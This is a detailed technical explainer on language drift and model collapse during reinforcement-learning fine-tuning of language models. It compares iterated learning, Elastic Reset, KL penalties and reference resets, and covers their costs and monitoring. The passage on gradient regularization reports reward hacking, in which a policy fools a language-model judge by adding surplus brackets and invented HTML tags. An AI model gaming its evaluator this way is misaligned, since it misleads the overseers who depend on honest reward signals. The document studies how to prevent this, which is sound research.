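In model collapse, a model trained on its own output loses rare words and constructions and becomes steadily less varied. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tracked this in two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on them to make the next model.

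The study measured how closely similarity in meaning matched similarity in grammatical form. In a systematic language, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" have the same structure because they describe the same kind of event. Llama 2's score on this measure rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so stopping the experiment early could have made self-training look like an improvement.

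Guo and colleagues argue that the bottleneck causes the early rise by creating structure, as in Kirby's simulations. To check that the rise didn't come only from removing noise, they repeated the experiment starting from artificial text that was already fully regular. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak support for this explanation. It later fell much further, to 0.33.

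Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted 8.7. Irregular verb forms became 42.7% less common by the tenth generation. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third, while "went" mostly survived to the end. The grammatical error "wringed" appeared without any reward training, so SIL's imitation phase could in principle cause drift of its own.

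Filtering prevented much of this, but only when it tested how well the text communicated. A larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could extract answers from it, whether its statements were consistent and whether a summary kept its meaning. Keeping the highest-scoring 70% of passages held the structure score at 0.48 in the tenth generation, compared with 0.33 for a random 70%, which was about the same as no filter. Irregular verb forms still became 15.3% less common when the highest-scoring passages were kept.

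Another way to prevent collapse is to keep adding human text. Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* reports on a May 2026 study in which a single real data point prevented collapse, however much generated data surrounded it. But the study used statistical models much simpler than a chatbot. One human sentence may keep such a model from failing completely, but a language model can't learn thousands of rare words from it. SSIL's replay supplies far more human text, which is probably why SSIL predicted human translations better than SIL.

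SIL also uses human data in every cycle. The inputs to the translation game are captions that people wrote in French, and the reward compares the output with human-written German. A message that loses too much of the French meaning will produce bad German. This may help explain why the English held up through about 67 cycles (200,000 steps at 3,000 teacher steps per cycle), though each cycle changes the model far less than one of Guo and colleagues' generations. A system that generated its own prompts and scored its own answers would lack the protection of human data.

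*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study in which people and language models develop an artificial language together, argues that repeated self-training gradually shapes text to suit models rather than people. Fluency scores may not reveal this shift. SIL's English may be a mild example, since a language model rated it as more fluent than the initial model's English but human volunteers did not.

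### Cycles of reward training and retraining at scale

DeepSeek-R1 went through one similar cycle in 2025, when DeepSeek retrained its base model on filtered output from a reward-trained model and then trained for reward again. Restarting from the base weights removed any drift that wasn't present in the filtered examples. Lu and colleagues had found that such resets held back the task score, but DeepSeek had about 800,000 examples to restore what the reset lost, compared with 200 short imitation steps in SIL.

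DeepSeek also discarded mixed-language reasoning before retraining, whereas SIL has no explicit filter and relies on greedy sampling and limited imitation. A filter catches only the faults its designers thought of, but unlike greedy sampling, it can remove a fault that has become the model's most probable output. The benchmark scores DeepSeek published after each stage measure ability, so they don't show how much the retraining improved the language.

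The newer self-training experiments leave similar gaps. Ren and colleagues' DPO test included a kind of reward, but they measured the length and helpfulness of replies. Guo and colleagues measured the language in detail but didn't train for reward. A direct test at this scale would train one model continuously for reward and another in SIL cycles, then compare their language at the same task score.

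### What iterated learning costs

SIL added little running time in the translation game. Lu and colleagues trained with SIL for 200,000 steps in 18 hours, one hour more than reward training alone, and SSIL took as long as replay. However, the models were small, and no message was longer than 40 tokens.

For a reasoning model, most of the extra compute would go to generating the teacher's samples. Suppose each step uses 512 answers of 20,000 tokens, with 3,000 steps of reward training and 200 steps of imitation. The teacher generates about 31 billion tokens during reward training and another 2 billion for the student to imitate, an increase of about 7%. The student then has to train on those 2 billion tokens. If a program or a fixed reward model provides the reward, there is no listener to adapt, so the listener's adaptation phase is unnecessary.

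Developers also need to store the student's weights while the teacher trains. The two models don't have to be in GPU memory at the same time, because the teacher can write all its samples before the student is loaded. A KL penalty takes more GPU memory, since the reference model has to score every text during reward training.

Tuning could take more compute than training. In the follow-up, Lu and colleagues considered two values of *k*₁, three of *k*₂ and three of *k*₂′, for 18 combinations. SSIL adds α, with nine listed values, so a full search would take 162 runs. The best *k*₁ also depends on the learning rate, because larger updates make the teacher drift in fewer steps. Ending the teacher phase at a set KL divergence from the student, instead of after a fixed number of steps, might make one setting work across more runs, but Lu and colleagues didn't try this.

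## Resetting the weights, and a direct comparison of the methods

Seeded iterated learning (SIL) brings the policy back towards natural English by training it again. Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the extra training and overwrites the policy's weights with an average of earlier ones. For comparison, they reran replay, a KL penalty and SIL in the translation game, and the NLPO mask on film reviews. Their paper compares methods that had mostly appeared in separate experiments, though two of the reruns did not match the published results.

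### How Elastic Reset works

The average is an exponential moving average (EMA), in which recent weights count most. It starts as a copy of the initial model and changes a little after every update of the policy:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

Here θ is the policy's weights, θ̄ is the average and η is the decay, a number just below 1. Training then repeats one cycle:

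1. Train the policy for reward as usual, updating the EMA along the way.
2. After *n* steps, replace the policy's weights with the EMA.
3. Set the EMA back to the initial model.

PPO also trains a value function, a network that predicts at each token how much reward the finished text will earn. Each update uses this prediction as its baseline. Elastic Reset doesn't reset this network, so the policy restarts with a better baseline than it had at first. In an appendix, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared a value function that kept learning with a frozen one. Both runs reached the same reward, but the one with the frozen value function drifted more. A good value function therefore seems to limit drift, though the experiment didn't compare resets that keep the value function with resets that discard it.

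The method adds very little overhead. The EMA is never run on any text, so it can stay in ordinary CPU memory, whereas the reference model for a KL penalty has to score every text.

### All the methods in the translation game

Noukhovitch and colleagues trained each method five times for 50,000 updates. Elastic Reset used a decay of 0.99, a reset every 23,000 updates and a very small KL penalty.

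| Method | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| First model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reward only | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| SIL | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Replay | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset finished 0.3 BLEU lower in German than reward-only training and 6.7 higher in English. It also had the best English score at every German score it reached, so the result doesn't depend only on the final checkpoint. Its advantage over replay is clearer in German than in English, where replay's score varied by about 1 point between runs.

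The comparison in this table puts the KL penalty at a disadvantage, because the researchers measured divergence from a separate language model, trained on the English side of the translated talks, rather than from the initial translation model. Lu and colleagues also used a separate language model in 2020, so neither experiment provides much evidence about the penalty that developers normally use.

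The timing of the final scores favours Elastic Reset. The second reset came at 46,000 updates, only 4,000 before the end, so the policy had little time to drift again. But after the first reset, the German score recovered within 5,000 updates and the English score did not fall back to its earlier level.

### What a reset changes

After *k* updates, the initial model's share of the EMA is η^*k*. With a decay of 0.99, that share is 37% after 100 updates, 0.004% after 1,000 and about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ after 23,000. If the EMA does change after every update, as the paper describes, then by the time of a reset it is effectively an average of only the last few hundred policies. Step 2 then replaces the latest weights with a smoothed version of themselves, rather than returning the policy part of the way to the initial model. Step 3 has no lasting effect, because the initial model's share of the EMA becomes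 negligible again long before the next reset.

Results in the appendix support this for the translation game. Without step 3, the method scored 32.9 in German and 36.3 in English, compared with 33.0 and 36.3 for the full method in the same table. Resetting the policy all the way to the initial model gave lower scores, 32.5 in German and 33.3 in English.

Smoothing can help because each REINFORCE update moves the weights partly in a random direction, and averaging cancels much of that movement. If the random part harms the English more than the German, the averaged model will write better English with little loss in task performance. The worse English after a full reset is harder to explain, since the initial model scored 36.2. The English-to-German model may be responsible. It kept learning throughout, so it had adapted to the drifted English and could have pulled the reset policy back towards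 it.

The film-review experiments don't fit this account. Their decay was 0.995, which corresponds to averaging over about the last 200 updates, and the weights were reset every 17 epochs, or roughly 21,800 updates. Step 3 should again have made no difference, yet the version without it drifted more at high rewards than the full method. In another test, the researchers ran PPO for 100 epochs, or some 128,000 updates, and tracked its EMA without ever resetting. The policy had almost reached the maximum reward before its EMA began to improve. An average over about 200 updates would have followed the policy much more closely.

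The paper doesn't discuss this mismatch. One possible explanation is that the film-review code updated the EMA far less often than the weights. With one update per epoch, for example, the EMA would still be 92% initial model at the first reset, and the reset would undo most of the training. Elastic Reset may therefore have worked as a partial return to the initial model in the film-review experiment and as smoothing in the other.

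Anyone who copies the published decay should first check how often the code applies it. For the initial model to still make up half of the EMA after 23,000 updates, the decay would have to be about 0.99997.

### Film reviews and the strength of the penalty

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared Elastic Reset with PPO and NLPO on film reviews. All three methods included a KL penalty, with a coefficient β of 0.1 for PPO and 0.001 for Elastic Reset.

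| Model | Sentiment | Perplexity on human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before reward training | 0.489 ± 0.01 | 32.45 ± 0.13 |
| PPO | 0.596 ± 0.02 | 33.45 ± 0.40 |
| NLPO | 0.558 ± 0.06 | 33.12 ± 0.74 |
| Elastic Reset | 0.611 ± 0.02 | 33.32 ± 0.23 |

The final scores don't show whether Elastic Reset or PPO is better, because both differences are smaller than their errors. The evidence for Elastic Reset is the curve of perplexity against sentiment, where it did better at every level of reward. Its penalty was weak, so the policy earned reward quickly and at first drifted further than PPO did, but the resets then removed much of that drift.

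The researchers also varied β, trying values from 0.01 to 1 for PPO, as well as no penalty at all. A larger β gave less drift at each level of sentiment, but the policy learned more slowly. PPO's usual setting was therefore a compromise between limiting drift and learning quickly enough for the length of the run. With more time, a stronger penalty might have closed some of the gap with Elastic Reset. Elastic Reset was less sensitive to β. It did best at 0.001, but values ten times larger or smaller gave similar curves. Without any penalty, it matched the best PPO run that had one, so on this task a developer could drop the penalty and the reference model that goes with it.

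The simpler versions of the method also beat PPO here. Resetting only to the EMA worked better at low rewards because it lost less progress, and resetting to the initial model worked better at high rewards because it allowed less drift. The curves were similar whether resets came every 10, 17, 26 or 35 epochs, and the method also worked with decays from 0.95 to 0.999. More than two resets brought no further improvement.

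### A technical assistant with 7 billion parameters

The largest test used LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, which Noukhovitch and colleagues trained to answer questions from the Stack Exchange websites. The reward model was trained to predict which of two answers got more upvotes, and it was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers trained only a small set of LoRA weights, so the EMA was small too. Both PPO and Elastic Reset used a β of 0.02.

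| Measure | Before reward training | PPO | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in reward | 0 | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Perplexity on human answers | 4.43 | 4.62 | 4.57 |
| HumanEval, solved at first attempt | 11.0% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| HumanEval, solved within ten attempts | 12.7% | 10.7% | 13.0% |

PPO lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Elastic Reset avoided that damage, but it did less to preserve the model's ability to predict human answers, as measured by perplexity. The loss per token rose by 0.042 nats under PPO and by 0.031 under Elastic Reset, so about three-quarters of the rise remained even though the programming score was back at its starting level.

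The errors in the table come from scoring the models with three reward models, not from repeating the training, so it's unclear how much another run would differ. The last reset again came late, at epoch 520 of 600. It sharply reduced the KL from the initial model and left the reward about the same, whereas the first reset, at epoch 260, had changed little. The experiment had no human ratings of the answers.

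Noukhovitch and colleagues say that the method is sensitive to how often resets occur and that they chose the interval by watching for signs of overfitting. But in the film-review results, the interval hardly mattered. A good interval for one task may not carry over to another. They also reset every trainable weight, though work on other networks suggests that large models may benefit from resetting only some. Scoring LLaMA with three reward models only partly makes up for testing on the reward used in training, since all three were trained on the same kind of upvotes and could share blind spots. The researchers wanted a separate "gold" reward model like the one Gao and colleagues used, but no open benchmark offered one at the time.

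### Two results that did not reproduce

SIL scored lower than plain reward training in both languages, and lower than the frozen model as well. Its English score also varied by 4.4 points between runs, far more than any other method's. The table gives the German and English BLEU scores from the 2020 paper by Lu and colleagues and from both reruns. The papers computed BLEU differently, so scores are comparable only within a row.

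| Experiment | Before joint training | Reward only | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, LSTM | 15.7 / 29.4 | 27.1 / 14.5 | 28.3 / 29.4 |
| Rerun, LSTM | 18.0 / 32.6 | 30.3 / 30.0 | 24.3 / 27.7 |
| Rerun, transformer | 23.8 / 36.2 | 33.2 / 29.6 | 28.2 / 27.3 |

The main rerun used transformers, the design behind current language models, whereas Lu and colleagues had used LSTMs, an older kind of network. This change can't explain SIL's failure, because SIL failed just as clearly with LSTMs.

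The gradient estimator is a better candidate. Lu and colleagues trained their teachers with the Gumbel method, while Noukhovitch and colleagues used the noisier REINFORCE. SIL depends on the length of its teacher phase, so a length that suits one estimator could be wrong for the other. Noukhovitch and colleagues mention similar preliminary results with Gumbel, but don't say whether those included SIL.

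Noukhovitch and colleagues suspect that the pretrained models explain the difference in results. Theirs were stronger, scoring 38.5 BLEU for French to English on a test set of talks, compared with 32.2 for the model of Lu and colleagues. There was also much less drift to correct. Reward-only training lowered the English score by 2.6 points in the LSTM rerun, compared with 14.9 in the original. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute part of that gap to earlier papers, which kept training after the German had stopped improving and so only added drift.

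A lack of drift would explain why SIL didn't help, but not why it ended 6 points below reward-only training in German in the LSTM rerun. Some part of the cycle was doing harm, and the imitation phase is the most likely cause. Lu and colleagues had found that students often wrote more natural English than the teachers they copied, but the rerun couldn't reproduce an advantage of the student over its teacher.

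Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The researchers tuned SIL extensively and worked with its developers for many months, and two of the researchers, Florian Strub and Aaron Courville, had co-written the SIL paper. SIL's failure with a stronger pretrained model and a standard estimator shows that the method is fragile, though the original gains may well have been real for the models and settings used.

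NLPO is a simpler case because Noukhovitch and colleagues reran it with the original software library on the same film-review task. They contacted Ramamurthy and colleagues and then corrected a mistake in the default settings. After that, their validation curves matched the published ones, but their test scores were still lower. One of NLPO's authors agreed that the new scores should stand.

The rerun and the original paper disagree less than they appear to. The rerun refreshed the mask at an interval of 50. If that interval is measured in the same units as in the original paper, the matching original result is a sentiment score of 0.603, which is within one standard error of the rerun's 0.558 ± 0.06. The original paper's best result came from a different interval, and the rerun provides no evidence that the mask improves on PPO.

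### Averaged weights as a moving reference

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) uses the EMA as the reference model for the KL penalty and never copies it into the policy. The EMA's decay is 0.99, the same as in the translation game.

This changes what the penalty limits. Suppose every update moves the weights by the same small amount *v*. The EMA then trails the policy by about 99*v*, however long training has lasted. For a small difference δ between two sets of weights, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the approximation

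$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the model's probabilities respond to each weight. With δ = 99*v*, the penalty depends on how fast the policy is moving and not on how far it has come. A policy that drifts slowly can go any distance at a low penalty.

WARP limits the distance in a later stage. Ramé and colleagues train several policies separately, merge their weights, and mix the result with the initial model:

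$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{merged}}$$

The developer sets the initial model's share directly by choosing λ, whereas in Elastic Reset that share depends on the decay and the interval. The mixture can be the starting point for another round. Each round requires several complete training runs, but the final model is no slower to use. Ramé and colleagues compare policies by the reward they reach at a given KL, which does not measure language directly.

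*EMA Policy Gradient* also replaces the fixed reference with an EMA, and it estimates the KL more exactly. Its evidence is about ability. It reports that, with both changes, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 53.9% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition questions.

### Resetting the reference instead of the policy

In work on reasoning models, a "reset" now usually means replacing the reference model with the current policy, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Despite the similar name, this has nearly the opposite effect on drift to Elastic Reset. It leaves the policy unchanged and removes the penalty for drift that has already happened, whereas Elastic Reset changes the policy's weights to undo that drift.

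*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, describes ProRL, a 2025 recipe for keeping long runs going. Training can stall after a few hundred steps because the KL from a fixed reference has grown so large that it dominates the objective. ProRL replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's stored state.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe such training at NVIDIA. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight consecutive runs, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on programming contests dropped sharply. After a reset, the scores continued to rise.

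The third run ended with something close to language drift. Responses suddenly became longer, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop, so Liu and colleagues penalised responses that didn't end properly. They noticed the problem because they were tracking response length, along with KL, benchmark scores and entropy (how varied the policy's choices are). They didn't measure fluency, so they could have missed a subtler fault.

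*ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar benefit for reasoning. Resetting its reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak performance than never resetting it. The method could also recover a model whose performance had already dropped, but starting from the earlier, better checkpoint gave a higher final score.

There are two recent explanations for why reference resets help. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that REINFORCE can make the best response extremely rare while the average reward keeps rising. In their example, training needs exponentially many steps to recover the best response, even though the initial model gives it at least one time in six. A KL penalty towards the initial model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak enough to let the policy improve. If the reference moves, developers can use a strong penalty,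 and the policy reaches the best response through many small, safe steps.

"Best" in this proof means highest reward. If jargon earns one more point than English, jargon is the best response, and a method that reliably reaches it is worse for the language than one that stops before reaching it.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer the other explanation, and this time they had a gold reward model to test it. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and counted how often the gold model preferred the summary to one written by a person:

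| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, repeated resets lead to the same best policy as a smaller β. But no fixed β the researchers tried matched the resets, so a weaker penalty can't be the whole explanation. They found that if training continued long enough after each reset, the policy settled where small changes in its weights barely affected the reward and where the reward model agreed better with the gold model. On this explanation, sharp peaks in the reward are often places where the policy exploits an error in the reward model.

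The benefit was less consistent in a second experiment, on general instructions. Resets did slightly better than a fixed penalty at 0.5 billion parameters, slightly worse at 1.5 billion, and clearly worse at 3 billion, with 49.2% of comparisons won against 52.8%. A more direct method did best at all three sizes. Ackermann and colleagues call it gradient regularization, and it subtracts a term for the steepness of the expected reward *J*:

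$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

The extra calculation added about 90 milliseconds to a training step of roughly 7.5 seconds. In one test, another language model judged answers to mathematics problems, and the policy trained without regularization learned to fool it by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. A KL penalty and gradient regularization both prevented the worst of this. The evaluation measured win rates, accuracy and KL, so it showed that the answers were more often right but not whether the surrounding text read naturally.

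If developers use the reference to preserve the initial model's abilities, *What Broke & Why* advises against refreshing it unless the algorithm was designed for a moving reference. It recommends keeping the original reference and either raising β or stopping earlier. It describes a warning sign, typically seen between steps 100 and 300, in which the task reward rises steadily while the KL grows without limit and held-out test scores fall. Resetting the reference restarts the measured KL from zero, so developers who want to see that sign need to keep measuring the distance from the initial model separately.

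## Choosing a method and counting its cost

Someone about to start a run can narrow the choice quickly, because each method needs something that not every project has.

| What the developer lacks | What this rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The original pretraining data | Replay of that data | Replay of similar public text, or of text that the initial model writes |
| Images paired with the task's texts | Grounding in images | Every method that needs only text |
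| GPU memory for a second model | A top-p mask from a separate model, and a KL penalty whose reference stays on the GPU | Replay, a fixed list of blocked tokens, an EMA in CPU memory, or a KL penalty with LoRA |
| A differentiable reward | The Gumbel method that the original SIL experiments used | Every other method, and SIL with REINFORCE |

A reward is differentiable if the optimiser can compute how a small change in each token's probability would change it. The German loss in the translation game is differentiable, but a human rating or an automated check gives only a score. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO need only a score, so differentiability matters mainly for SIL. When Noukhovitch and colleagues ran SIL with REINFORCE, it did worse than plain reward training.

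The kind of reward is a good guide to which of the remaining methods to try first. With a learned reward model, a KL penalty towards the fixed initial model is the natural first choice, because it also keeps the policy on text that the reward model can score reliably. If a program checks the answers, a weak penalty may be enough, and training on readable examples before reward training may be a better use of effort. If a listener is learning too, freezing it adds no overhead. The other methods make more sense once a short pilot run has shown a specific fault.

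### Compute

The following figures are rough calculations, not measurements. For a model with *N* parameters, a forward pass is usually estimated to take 2*N* operations per token, since each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6*N* per token, because the backward pass needs twice as many operations as the forward pass. A policy that generates a token and then trains on it therefore uses about 8*N*.

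| Addition | Extra operations per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| KL reference of the same size | 2*N* | 25% |
| Masking model of the same size | 2*N* | 25% |
| Replay of as many tokens as the policy writes | 6*N* | 75% |
| SIL imitation phase as long as the reward phase | 8*N* | 100% |
| EMA of the weights | Almost none | About 0% |

The SIL figure includes 2*N* operations for the teacher to generate each token and 6*N* for the student to train on it. An EMA takes about three operations per weight per update, but one update may cover a million tokens.

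Suppose a policy with 7 billion parameters generates a billion tokens. The basic run takes 5.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 39 hours on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A KL reference adds about 10 hours. Replaying as many tokens as the policy generates adds about 29 hours, and an imitation phase of the same size adds about 39. Smaller amounts of replay or imitation add less. For example, replaying one token for every hundred generated adds only 0.75% to the basic run.

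This count leaves out prompts, the reward model and the extra compute for attention in long texts. PPO's value network can add another 8*N* if it is as large as the policy, and each further update on the same batch adds 6*N*. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, *N* is the number of active parameters. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reward training of such a model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active. A KL reference for it needs only as much compute as one for a 63-billion-parameter model, but storing it takes about 2 terabytes in 16-bit precision.

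Operations are also a poor guide to running time. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for one of the main open training tools, notes that generation is often the main bottleneck. A KL reference doesn't slow generation down, so it usually adds less than 25% to the running time. A masking model has to run before every token, so the same 2*N* operations could nearly double generation time. In InstructGPT, eight replayed examples per text would mean seven times the operations if all texts were equally long, but the training time only doubled.

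### Memory

A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB of memory in 16-bit precision. Full training with the common Adam optimiser needs about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and running averages, or 112 GB, so keeping one more copy of the model adds about an eighth to that total.

The methods differ in when they need that copy. A KL reference can stay in CPU memory while the policy generates text. *Config Explanation*, the settings guide for verl, another open training library, recommends this for models above 7 billion parameters. A masking model has to stay on the GPU throughout generation, along with its own cache of the text so far. SIL's student can stay on disk while the teacher trains, and replay needs no second model unless the initial model generates the replayed text.

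An EMA should use 32-bit precision, which takes 28 GB of CPU memory for this model. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits. With a decay of 0.99, each update moves the average 1% of the way toward the policy, and rounding often removes such a small change. The average could then stay at the initial model for the whole run.

### What the training libraries do by default

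Several libraries now start without a KL penalty.

| Library | Default KL setting | Related settings |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, from Hugging Face | 0 | Can mix the current policy into the reference every 512 steps, off by default |
| verl | Off | Separate switches for a penalty in the loss and one in the reward |
| Unsloth | 0 | Loads no reference model |
| EasyDeL | 0.04 | Can update the reference every 64 steps, off by default |

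The Unsloth settings come from its *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, and the EasyDeL settings come from its *grpo config*. Hugging Face explains its choice by citing recent studies in which GRPO worked without the penalty, and says that leaving it out has become common practice. But even when a model can score well without the penalty, the penalty can still affect how its text reads.

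With a coefficient of zero, TRL also doesn't record KL. It doesn't log sample texts by default either, so a developer who keeps the defaults has no penalty, no KL curve and no sample texts. Setting the coefficient to a tiny value such as 10⁻⁶ makes TRL load the reference model and record KL with practically no penalty, but this requires an extra forward pass.

verl's defaults have similar gaps. It logs no validation texts and saves no periodic checkpoints. It also validates with greedy sampling, so a policy that chooses jargon 9% of the time might show none in validation. Developers who turn on the penalty in the reward should check its strength, because verl's guide gives 0.005 in the sample configuration and 0.001 in the explanation.

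TRL's optional reference updates quickly reduce the initial model's share of the reference. Each update combines 60% of the current policy with 40% of the old reference, so that share falls to about 1% after five updates, or 2,560 steps. The Swift library added reference updates in May 2025, according to its *GRPO* documentation.

Support for the other methods is patchy:

- **Replay.** Version 0.10.2 of OpenRLHF removed its replay setting because it "was never wired up in the trainer", according to OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*. Anyone who had used that setting to protect the language was getting no replay at all. OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* describes a pretraining-style loss in the supervised trainer, so developers can alternate between the two trainers, but mixing the losses at every step requires their own code.
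- **Masking.** The NLPO mask is part of RL4LMs, the library that Ramamurthy and colleagues released in 2022. TRL can block a list of tokens or use top-p sampling, and it includes two stability fixes from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, both off by default. It has no setting for reusing the sampling mask in the update. One recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses top-p sampling at 0.99, which keeps the error from top-p small, together with a limit of 100 tokens and no KL penalty.
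- **Resets.** OpenRLHF can track an EMA of the policy but lists no setting for copying it back into the policy during training. Elastic Reset therefore needs a small addition to the code.

### A monitoring routine

With a fixed routine, the decision to stop or reset a run depends less on who is watching it. The numbers below are untested rules of thumb.

1. **Before training,** choose a fixed set of prompts and have the initial model answer them twice. The difference between the two sets shows how much each measure varies by chance. Set the limits for stopping now, before a rising reward makes them tempting to relax.
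2. **Every ten steps or so,** log the reward, response length, share of responses cut off at the limit, entropy and KL from the original initial model. If scoring every text is too expensive, scoring one in 20 adds only about 1% to the compute.
3. **At 20 to 50 checkpoints,** measure the policy's perplexity on human text and the likelihood of its own samples under a separate language model. Run a held-out version of the task and at least one test of an unrelated skill. Ramamurthy and colleagues' library also computes the share of distinct words and word pairs, which helps to detect repetition. For a reasoning model, add a legibility grade and the share of words in the intended language.
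4. **At the same checkpoints,** read about 60 random samples, then the ten with the highest reward and the ten with the highest KL. Use the sampling settings that users will get.

Someone who reads 60 samples has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one text in 20. With 20 samples the chance is only 64%. For a fault that affects one text in 100, a reader would need about 300 samples to have the same 95% chance, so rarer faults have to be found with automatic measures. Once a reader has seen a fault, a simple search can often count it in thousands of texts.

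A developer should stop the run if a drift measure passes its limit, or if the held-out score falls at two checkpoints in a row while the reward rises. The best place to restart is the last checkpoint before the measure began to move, which may be well before it reached the limit. Restarting with the same settings will probably produce the same drift, so the developer should change one of them first. OpenRLHF can automatically save the checkpoint with the best evaluation score, but if that score measures only the task, the saved model may have drifted badly.

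### Symptoms and first remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | First remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens | A reward model that scores repetition highly, or a policy that has stopped ending its answers | Read the highest-scoring texts, correct the reward, penalise missing endings, go back to an earlier checkpoint |
| Over-long messages | No cost for length, or a loss that gives long answers more weight | Add a length penalty, change how the loss averages tokens |
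| Mixed languages | Several languages in pretraining, or stray tokens in rewarded answers | Reward consistent language, use top-p sampling with the same mask in the update, start from filtered examples |
| Fluent but wrong text | A listener that has adapted to the policy, or a reward that never checks meaning | Freeze the listener, test with people, replay paired human examples, add an image or fact check |
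| Stalled reward | A dominant KL penalty, a mask that is too tight, or prompts whose answers all score the same | Weaken the penalty or mask, change the difficulty of the prompts |
| Sudden late collapse | Numerical errors, or a growing conflict between the task and the replayed text | Go back to a checkpoint, compare the probabilities from sampling and training, replay text closer to the task |

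The remedy for overlong answers depends on how the loss combines tokens. In its first stage, *Ring-Zero* gave every token in the batch equal weight. This encouraged long reasoning, but the answers became repetitive and far too long. In the second stage, the researchers averaged the loss within each answer first, so long and short answers counted equally. Hugging Face advises against that average because it favours short answers when they are right and long ones when they are wrong. A developer who switches to it should therefore log the lengths of right and wrong answers separately.

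If a KL penalty has stalled the reward, one alternative to resetting the reference is to reduce β in stages. Ackermann and colleagues tried this with the original reference and found that it worked better than a fixed β but not as well as resets. It is still a reasonable first step for someone worried about drift, because the recorded KL continues to measure divergence from the original reference. A clip ratio that is too low can also stall a run, because it removes the updates for many tokens, as *DeepSeek-R1* reports.

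A sudden collapse may start with a numerical mismatch rather than a change in the language. Large projects often use one program to write the policy's texts and another to train on them, and the two give slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Ring-Zero* reports that when the KL penalty was removed from the first stage on a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, this gap grew until the reward crashed. The run stayed stable with the penalty. The project also used 32-bit precision for the two calculations most sensitive to rounding. If the gap starts to grow before the text gets worse, the developer should fix the numerical problem first.

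### Combining methods

Most remedies work on different parts of training, so developers can combine them, but the extra compute adds up. Using a KL penalty with an equal amount of replay takes 16*N* per token, twice the basic compute.

Researchers have tested several pairs of methods. InstructGPT needed both replay and a KL penalty. SSIL combined replay with iterated learning, and grounding worked best with a fluency reward. Elastic Reset did best with a small KL penalty and also worked with LoRA. NLPO added little to an existing KL penalty.

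Combining a mask with a KL penalty can also help when the policy must work without the mask after training. In Martin and colleagues' experiments on artificial scenes, a policy trained for use without its mask scored 49% on the task, but its questions had a perplexity of about 100,000 under a separate language model. Adding a KL penalty during training reduced the perplexity to about 100 but lowered the task score to 31%. On photographs, the policy needed the mask even with the penalty.

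*Ring-Zero* combines a penalty with a restart from the pretrained weights:

1. Train for reward with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, replacing the reference every 400 steps.
2. Have the trained model solve each problem several times, keep the shortest correct solution, and let the model cut what it considers redundant.
3. Fine-tune the original base model on these solutions.
4. Train the result for reward again, without a KL penalty.

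The score on the 2026 AIME contest rose from 84.2% after the first step to 88.1% after the third and 92.5% after the fourth. A language model also judged the reasoning more comprehensible than that of four other models on 90 AIME problems. The judge didn't compare the stages with one another, so the restart's effect on readability is unknown.

Other combinations are plausible but seem untested. Adding 1% replay to Elastic Reset would create very little overhead, and the replayed text would supply human language, which an average of the policy's own weights can't. A mask from the initial model could also be combined with a KL penalty. The mask would block the rarest tokens, and the penalty would limit how many moderately unlikely ones build up over a text. For a reasoning model, replaying readable solutions and rewarding language consistency could discourage terse, note-like reasoning as well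 as mixed languages.

Elastic Reset and frequent reference updates would probably work against each other. The reset moves the policy away from its latest, most drifted state. A recently updated reference is a copy of that state, so the KL penalty would pull the policy back towards it.
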